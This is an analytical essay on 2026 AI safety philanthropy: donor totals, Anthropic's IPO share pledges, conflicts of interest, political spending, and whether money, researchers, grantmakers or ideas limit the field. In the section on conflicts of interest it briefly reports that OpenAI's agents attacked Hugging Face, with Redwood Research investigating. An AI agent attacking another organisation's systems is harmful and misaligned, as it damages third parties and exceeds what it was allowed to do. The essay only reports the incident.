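Coefficient's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Longview mostly advises other rich donors, Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit, and Astralis pools gifts from more than a dozen donors in several countries. Tallinn was the Survival and Flourishing Fund's only funder until Moskovitz joined him in 2026. Schmidt Sciences belongs to Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and his wife,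 Wendy.

Coefficient's spending on AI safety has grown especially fast. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it reportedly spent $46 million in 2023. The 2025 figure, $409 million, is nearly nine times that. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* cites an outside tally of $336 million for 2017 to 2024, an average of $42 million a year, which is consistent with the 2023 figure. However, the $409 million combines two of Coefficient's funds, and $85 million of it comes from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Excluding that fund, spending still rose about sevenfold in two years.

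### Overlaps, pledges and grants that aren't research

Some money may appear in the table twice. Moskovitz supplies $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, and planned to give Lightcone Commons about $5 million for its first round. It isn't clear whether Coefficient's $1 billion includes those sums. Longview's figure could overlap more, since most of the money it directs belongs to other donors. But even if all of Longview's $200 million also appeared in other rows, the total would still be almost $1.6 billion.

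Unpaid pledges are a larger problem for the 2026 column. By the start of November, Coefficient's public database listed about $287 million of grants for the year from the two funds. Manifund found three grants missing from the database: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to the safety group Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute. These bring the total to roughly $530 million, so nearly half of the planned $1 billion was not yet public.

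The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising over $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but it had not published a list of them by November. The programme includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. The foundation plans to invest more than $1 billion in a year across all its programmes, a total that includes grants it has approved but not yet paid.

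Pledges can also be too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main round to distribute $14–28 million, but then recommended $63 million. The Navigation Fund, by contrast, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but it seems not to have carried out the plan, which is no longer on its website.

Much of donors' money goes to things other than research. In 2025, Coefficient granted over $140 million for technical safety research, about a third of its $409 million total. It also pays for policy work, training, events, shared offices and career advice. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, has given $5.7 million of its roughly $9.2 million in grants to people changing careers. Lightcone Commons' funders gave $275,000 to Manifold Markets, a website where people bet on future events.

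Counting these grants as research spending overstates the present research effort. They may still be good uses of money, since a person who changes careers today may produce research in three years. If Coefficient's proportion held for every funder in the table, philanthropists would spend about $0.6 billion on technical research in 2026, roughly what Anthropic alone spends on catastrophic-risk safety research on the narrow estimate.

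### Money from AI companies

Much of this funding comes from people and organisations with a stake in the companies whose risks they want to reduce. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Macroscopic invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Tallinn led the first of those rounds, which raised $124 million in 2021, and attends Anthropic's board meetings as an observer, according to the newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI.

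Together with Lightcone Commons, which both Tallinn and Moskovitz support, these funders account for about four fifths of the expected total for 2026. This means that few large funders have no connection to a frontier lab. The money isn't necessarily all profit from AI, because Moskovitz and Tallinn were rich before Anthropic existed.

Future giving may depend much more heavily on AI wealth. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects this wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on how highly investors value those companies.

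A crash could therefore cut safety budgets suddenly. Something similar happened in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the field's main donors, and some people had already left their jobs to start safety projects. Many safety donors come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which donations do the most good. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, says that effective altruists have learned since the collapse not to rely too heavily on one funder. But safety research still relies heavily on Coefficient, which supplies over half of the expected total for 2026.

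Paying for safety research with AI shares has some merit. If models improve faster than people expect, the danger probably grows, but the shares also rise and pay for more research. If progress stalls, the shares fall when less money is needed. This works only while share prices follow progress in AI. A price war between labs could ruin their investors without slowing progress, and a serious accident could cut the value of the shares just as the need for research became obvious.

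### What Anthropic's listing could bring

Anthropic (2026) had not yet priced its shares when it announced its filing on 26 October. On 18 November it sold 980 million of them at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the same total.

The company, its staff and its founders have each promised to give shares away. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes the terms, and the values below use the closing price on 23 November, $87.64:

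| Who gives | Approximate value | When money could start to move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through its Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
| Staff, with matching shares from Anthropic | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven co-founders, 80% of their shares | $118 billion | Some in spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The founders' promise is the least certain. In its listing documents, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided when they will give, how much or to whom. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price in October. By the listing three weeks later, the same promise was worth $112 billion.

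Anthropic gives its staff a strong incentive to donate their shares. It adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each a newer employee pledges. A longer-serving employee can therefore direct $4 to charity by giving up $1, and Anthropic's other shareholders bear most of the cost because the extra shares dilute theirs. About half the staff take part. Many will probably put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants later. The law doesn't require these funds to pay out a minimum amount each year, so the money could stay there for years.

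All of these amounts depend on the share price. The company's and staff's commitments were worth about $156 billion when the shares traded at $95, and $144 billion four days later. Each $1 change in the share price changes their value by about $1.6 billion. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the Public Benefit Fund each time the company's value rises by half.

None of the three promises reserves money for catastrophic-risk research. If 1% of the $144 billion went to this research over ten years, it would provide $144 million a year, about as much as Coefficient's technical research grants in 2025. A 10% share would provide $1.4 billion a year. Anthropic's other recent promises suggest that the share could be small. It has committed $200 million to studying AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to placing early-career workers at non-profits, and $50 million to charities around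 San Francisco.

Charities that work on extreme poverty and animal welfare also hope to receive the money, and KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* describes how they are preparing for it. It also quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks AI donors may feel more urgency than earlier donors but says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

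### Can researchers criticise their donors' companies?

A donor who owns part of a lab could lose money if a grantee finds that the lab's model is dangerous. Even if the donor never interferes, the grantee may worry about losing the next grant and choose a question less likely to hurt the lab.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives the example of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' safety practices. Tallinn is its main funder, an Anthropic researcher advises it on matters including its rating method, and it publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. The article compares this to a drug company's early investor paying for the institute that tests the drug. The article says three downgrades suggest that SaferAI isn't simply being friendly, but argues that the arrangement is a problem whatever the ratings are.

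That is a good argument for disclosure, but weaker evidence that Tallinn's money produces lenient ratings. According to Manifund, his grant priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, several of which could reduce the value of his Anthropic shares. Selling shares also wouldn't remove any bias a donor has from friendship with a company's founders or from believing it is the most responsible lab.

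A funder's conflict of interest can also bias research against a lab. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate. Coefficient funds Redwood, and Coefficient's main donors had invested in OpenAI's closest rival. There is no sign that this affected the investigation, but OpenAI would have had grounds to complain if it had disliked the result.

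Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. They haven't named the non-profit, so outsiders can't tell whether money from Anthropic will eventually pay for research into Anthropic's models.

Coefficient also invests in for-profit companies that work on AI and biosecurity, and expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. In October 2026 it said that, by default, it and Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity with no role in AI policy. Coefficient wants to avoid a financial interest in companies that would be affected by policies it promotes.

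This is a stronger safeguard than disclosure because Coefficient gives up the profit. Coefficient could still benefit indirectly, since it also funds work on global health. If the shares did very well, it could decide that malaria needed less of its own money and spend more on something else. Still, that is a much weaker incentive than owning the shares.

Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. This rule protects its independence, but it also excludes donations from many people who care about AI safety and are about to become rich. If every funder adopted the rule, the field would have fewer conflicts of interest but probably much less money.

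Donors have power over grantees even when no AI company is involved. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation of a grant to a researcher because of his public statements, which it called contrary to its values. A donor is entitled to do this, but losing one funder does less harm to a researcher who has several.

### The criticism that a few donors created the alarm

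Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech industry culture, has mapped hundreds of groups that call for strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. Fortune (2025) reports that she traced much of their money to a small circle of effective altruists, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. She estimated that these donors had given more than $1 billion to efforts to study or reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Her later map puts the total at $2.879 billion. David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser, cited her research as evidence that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

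Weiss-Blatt is right that the money is concentrated. Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn supply well over half of it in the 2026 figures. A total in the billions is plausible too, since Manifund's database lists $3.5 billion in AI safety grants, some dating back to 2007, from more than 800 funders. Readers of a safety group's warning have good reason to ask who paid for it.

The spending totals don't show that donors manufactured public distrust of AI, as Sacks concludes. Some of the money spent on studying a risk pays for technical research, such as work on how to monitor AI agents, which isn't an attempt to make the public distrust anything. The totals also don't show how worried people would have been without the grants. Voters may object to AI because of their jobs, their electricity bills or their children's use of chatbots. To show that donors caused the distrust, one would need to compare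 the opinions of people the campaigns reached with those of similar people they didn't reach.

Donors to safety groups have paid for a large part of the AI safety field, but the field is small compared with the industry it studies. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spends $2.879 billion on computing in less than a month.

### When political money backfires

Some of the new wealth will go into politics. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards with both parties. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht expects lab staff to follow with their own money. He thinks it could do a lot of good, perhaps by helping presidential candidates find safety policies they can defend or by persuading a divided Congress to act.

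He worries that too much of it will go to the same few organisations. Visible spending by a narrow group provokes opponents and makes voters suspicious. He says high-profile industry spending has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI altogether.

He illustrates the problem with a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into a federal law and given CAISI, the government's testing centre, more money and authority. In exchange, it would have overridden many of the states' laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked the override to murders and school shootings but didn't discuss what the bill would do for safety.

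The groups did this because they expected a better offer as the public paid more attention to AI, and because they had built a coalition with child-safety groups, trade unions and populists who would never have accepted the trade. Leicht calls the strategy reasonable for any one organisation. But when nearly all the money supports the same strategy, a politician who cares about safety but disagrees with the coalition on something else has nobody to work with, and may expect attack ads for trying.

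Leicht admits that he liked the bill, and he thinks it would probably have failed anyway. One episode can't show that more money would make such conflicts worse. He proposes funding a wider range of groups, including some that disagree with the current coalition, which would be useful even if the coalition was right about the bill. It would also spread the risk for researchers, because a legislator who comes to see AI safety as a hostile campaign may be less willing to vote for CAISI's budget.

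## Is the work short of money, people or workable ideas?

Philanthropists expect to put about $1.8 billion into AI safety in 2026, more than three times as much as in 2025. How much extra research this buys depends on whether the field also has enough researchers and workable ideas. Suppose every project takes one researcher, one workable idea and $500,000. A field with 100 ideas, 40 researchers and $30 million has enough money for 60 projects but enough researchers for only 40. One more researcher would add a project, but another $500,000 or another idea would not. Economists call researchers the binding constraint here, meaning that a small increase in researchers would add more research than a small increase in any other input.

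Real projects are less rigid than this. A team can hire someone less experienced, or buy more computing power to save a good researcher's time, so a little more of any input usually helps somewhat. The constraint can also differ between kinds of work, which is one reason well-informed people in the field give different answers.

### How extra money can end up in salaries

Suppose 1,000 people do safety research for $200,000 a year each, and funders double the salary budget from $200 million to $400 million. If nobody else can do the work, employers bid against each other for the same 1,000 people until pay reaches $400,000, and the extra money buys no more research.

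Higher pay normally attracts some newcomers. The elasticity of supply, $\varepsilon$, is the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1%. If it is constant, doubling the budget multiplies the number of researchers by $2^{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$ and their pay by $2^{1/(1+\varepsilon)}$:

| Elasticity of supply | Researchers | Pay | Cost to funders of each added researcher |
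|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $400,000 | No researchers added |
| 0.25 | 1,149 | $348,000 | $1.3 million |
| 1 | 1,414 | $283,000 | $483,000 |
| 3 | 1,682 | $238,000 | $293,000 |

In the second row, an added researcher costs far more than one salary because the original 1,000 people get a raise too. The raise goes to the researchers, so society doesn't lose the money, but the funder could have spent it on something else. Universities and government institutes also have to match the higher pay or lose staff.

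The supply of researchers usually becomes more elastic with time. In the month after a big grant, only people who already have the skills can take the new jobs. A few years later, students have chosen different degrees and engineers have retrained, so the same budget supports more people at lower pay. Funding training can speed this up, though it produces no research at first.

AI labs and safety groups hire many of the same people, so lab salaries raise the minimum that safety groups can pay. An engineer who leaves a lab's capability research for a safety group adds to safety work and slows the lab down a little, but one who leaves the lab's safety team may add nothing overall.

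Funding has recently grown much faster than the workforce. Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, reports commitments to technical safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected total of over $1 billion in 2026. That is about a sixfold rise in two years, while the number of technical researchers would have risen by less than half at the 21% annual growth rate in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The growth rate is uncertain, and Coefficient counts grants when it commits to them, though some cover several years. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that money has become less scarce relative to people. A reader of the growth analysis estimated that the number of capability researchers rises by 30–40% a year, so the labs' demand for talent may be growing faster than the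 safety field.

### What rejected applications show

The best evidence of a shortage of money comes from grantmaking.ai, a small funding platform that gave away $1 million in a round that closed in July 2026. According to Manifund, which houses the platform, the round received 581 applications. Reviewers screened out 143 and endorsed 91. The platform funded 33, with an average grant of about $30,000.

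If every funded project was one the reviewers had endorsed, another 58 endorsed projects got no money. Giving each of them the average grant would have cost about $1.8 million, a thousandth of what philanthropists expect to give in 2026. This fund was clearly short of money, but the field as a whole had more than enough to cover the difference. Larger funders may not have wanted to check 58 small projects, since a $30,000 grant can take nearly as long to investigate as a much larger one.

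The 58 endorsed projects are much better evidence about the need for money than the 94% rejection rate. If another 1,000 people had sent in hopeless applications, the rate would have risen to 98% without any change in that need. Applying can take very little effort. BlueDot Impact's form for small, fast grants takes about 15 minutes, and Coefficient has to filter out proposals that seem to be AI-generated.

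A project that applies to several funders can also be counted as rejected more than once. Suppose 100 projects each apply to the same five funders, and each funder pays for a different 20. Every funder rejects 80% of its applicants, yet every project is funded. Some projects probably are counted more than once in practice, because Lightcone Commons imports applications from both grantmaking.ai and Manifund.

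The funding rate also depends on whether one counts all applications or only those shortlisted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is under 8% of all applications but 59% of the shortlist. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the project's £27 million.

Even endorsements are unreliable when good projects are rare. Suppose 50 of 500 applications are good, and a reviewer correctly judges 80% of both the good and the bad ones. The reviewer endorses 40 good projects and 90 bad ones, so less than a third of the endorsed projects are good. Lightcone Commons says that very few reliable signs separate good grants from bad ones, and that applicants have a reason to oversell themselves. Knowing what happened to the projects a fund liked but couldn't afford would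 help show whether it is short of money.

### The case that money is still short

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) argued that total funding was still too low. It said the opportunities Coefficient could recommend to outside donors were typically 2–5 times as cost-effective as the last dollars from its main backer, Good Ventures. It also argued that outside donors could support organisations and subjects that Good Ventures was badly placed to support, and that a wider group of donors would make a stronger coalition.

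If that is right, $1 million from a new donor did as much good as $2–5 million more from Good Ventures. Part of what the field lacked, then, was money from independent funders rather than money in general. A watchdog that refuses to take more than half its budget from one funder can't use a larger grant from that funder until somebody else gives more. Coefficient advises other donors and wants to recruit them, so it isn't a neutral judge of how badly the field needs them, but the argument makes sense for any field with one dominant funder.

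The shortage of money seems to come and go. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, recalls struggling to find worthy applications when he first recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021. By 2024 he found plenty, and in 2025 there were even more, many from organisations growing beyond what the fund could support. An earlier post, *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, suggested that one reason for such swings may be that researchers move into a newly popular field faster than funders do. In 2026 the funders seem to have caught up, at least for organisations they already know.

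### Founders

Coefficient Giving now says that people are scarcer than money. In September 2026 it invited proposals from people who want to start new AI safety organisations, and its *Project Tailwind* describes top talent as "the bottleneck to progress". It also employs talent scouts and pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder.

The sums on offer are large. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three stages:

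| Stage | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Testing an idea and building a team, over 9–18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launching and expanding an organisation, over 18–36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | A new organisation with an exceptional team, or the growth of a proven one |

Founders can pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries, and can ask for the next stage of funding as soon as the work goes well, even if their first grant hasn't run out.

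The money alone doesn't prove that founders are scarce, since a funder in a hurry might offer too much. But Coefficient has been looking for founders for a while. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see. Its examples of such work include advising governments in neglected countries and building software to protect AI models from theft.

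The field can have both hundreds of rejected applicants and a funder who can't find anyone to pay, because someone with a good plan for a three-month interpretability study can't necessarily run a 40-person security organisation. A funder knows which of its plans have no one to lead them, but it may never hear from an able person who gave up after two rejections. Lightcone Commons thinks few of the most competent people will stake their careers on philanthropic grants, partly because an average application takes more than six months.

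### Grantmakers and mentors

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people in the world decide where AI safety funding goes. If they handled the whole $1.8 billion expected in 2026, each would be responsible for $30–60 million on average.

Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser calls grantmakers the bottleneck. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he writes that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money usually sits in an account for another year. A grantmaker who costs $500,000 and manages $50 million is worth employing if they make those grants just 1% more useful. Yet Coefficient extended its application deadline in May 2026 because too few people had applied.

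A commenter who had recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. He named five established groups, including the evaluators METR and Apollo, that he thought could each use another $10 million. The fund hires people for a month or two, and they direct millions of dollars in grants on common-sense grounds. He asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same.

Muehlhauser replied that a good group can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from other donors, or its extra projects may be worthwhile but fall below Coefficient's standard. It may have found new uses for money since its last grant, or still be waiting for a grantmaker to review it. Only the last two reasons involve a shortage of grantmakers. He also said new staff would spend much of their time working out what is missing and recruiting founders to supply it, which takes far longer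 per dollar granted than answering applications.

The reply explains why adding grantmakers could matter even when familiar groups are easy to fund, but it doesn't fully answer the question about speed. If large sums are idle, a funder could give more to groups it already trusts and accept some mistakes. Coefficient has since moved in that direction. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation.

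Most of the testimony about a shortage of grantmakers comes from people who work for Coefficient or depend on it. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to deploy, and discloses that Coefficient is the organisation's primary funder. But Mowshowitz, writing about a different fund, supports the claim, reporting that he spent well over the required hours and still couldn't seriously investigate every application that looked exciting.

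Muehlhauser said that several of his grantmaking colleagues had been successful straight out of university, but that his team could take on only so many junior people before it needed more experienced ones to supervise them. Research is similarly limited by its supply of mentors. Suppose one researcher in five can mentor, takes two trainees a year, and half of the trainees stay in the field. The workforce then grows by 20% a year, however many people want to join. A training programme might therefore turn away most of its applicants for lack of mentors, even if it has plenty of money and many of the people it rejects are able.

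### Are there enough workable ideas?

Some people doubt that the field knows what to do with more researchers. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* says that, with alignment theory anywhere near its current level, an unaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe. Its strategy is to fund technical work ambitious enough that it might still apply to such a system. On this view, another hundred researchers refining today's methods would add little.

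Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at the largest funder when it was still called Open Philanthropy, raised a milder doubt. He agreed that it had too few grantmakers, but wrote that when the team looked for what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start.

People who think there is plenty to do can cite Coefficient Giving's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for technical proposals that describes 21 research areas. It marks the areas the funder was especially eager to support, and others where it would set a high bar. By September 2026, Coefficient was saying there were more promising projects than people to work on them.

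Turning a list of research areas into a list of projects takes knowledge of those areas. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* describes a grantmaker who knew interpretability and theory well and funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom wouldn't otherwise have worked on AI safety. According to the post, other neglected areas will probably yield similarly good projects once someone takes responsibility for those areas. If so, the apparent shortage of workable ideas is partly a shortage of people who can recognise them.

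The two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone can agree that a better monitor for today's agents is ready to fund and still doubt that any such monitor would control a superintelligence. The monitor's value then depends on whether disasters from weaker systems make up much of the total risk, and on whether better monitoring gains time or helps researchers find something that works later.

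If workable ideas are scarce, money can still pay people to look for them. Suppose each attempt at a new approach has a 2% chance of working. Fifty independent attempts then have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. If all 50 rely on the same mistaken assumption, the chance may be close to zero, so a funder with this worry should care more about variety than about the number of grants. One of Coefficient's large bets on finding new ideas is Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, which will do what Coefficient calls rigorous alignment research.

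### Computing power, access and time

Many experiments on large models require a lot of computing. Coefficient now encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, and some companies give computing directly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. That is useful for a small study, but on the narrow estimate for Anthropic, each full-time safety researcher there has about $15 million of computing a year, which is 300 times as much. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, each researcher there has 30 times as much.

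Money can close most of that gap, but it can't buy access to a model that a lab hasn't released. Research on those models is limited by whether the lab permits it.

Money also cannot make up for a late start. An organisation that can at most double each year without becoming disorganised can grow from 10 people to 80 in three years. If its first large grant arrives two years late, it can reach only 20 in that time, whatever the size of the grant. Coefficient uses this reasoning to justify giving quickly, arguing that money received today is worth more than money received in two years. The argument is stronger the sooner one expects very powerful AI.

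The risk of a crash in AI shares would be another reason to hurry. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), a list of questions written for a strategy summit and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in November, asks how likely the frontier labs are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and how badly this would hurt safety funders. One of roughly five commenters said that Claude had put the chance at 10%, but that they would have guessed higher themselves.

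A 10% chance that a shareholding will lose 80% of its value reduces its expected value by 8%, which alone is a fairly weak reason to spend everything now. Another commenter suggested that a crash might do little harm, since money for safety would be worth less in that world. The larger danger may be to organisations that hire people because they have been promised money, and then have to dismiss staff who took years to train.

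### If computing could replace researchers

AI agents that could do safety research would change which input is scarce. Suppose $500,000 of computing could do as much work as one researcher does in a year. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.25, funders spent an extra $200 million and got 149 more researchers. The same sum spent on agents would do a year's work of 400 researchers. Nobody would have to train for years first, and money would again be the main constraint.

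Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers covered ten target failures and used 28 human researchers for comparison. This kind of comparison can show how agents perform on failures somebody has already identified, but not whether they would notice an unlisted danger or drop an approach that was never going to work. Ten failures are also too few to represent the whole field, especially the problems people expect only in systems much more capable than today's.

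People would still have to choose the questions and check the answers. If these tasks take a quarter of a researcher's time and agents do the rest instantly, each researcher can finish at most four times as many projects. Checking may also get harder, because agents could produce work that people can't judge, which is a problem for RLHF too.

Cheap automated research would also weaken the argument for spending quickly. A donor who expects capable agents in two years might save money to buy far more research then, though that research could come too late to influence the systems that matter. The labs would have the best agents first and could also use them for capability research. If agents made both kinds of research four times as fast, safety researchers would get more done in a year, but no more done by the time the labs reached a given level of capability.
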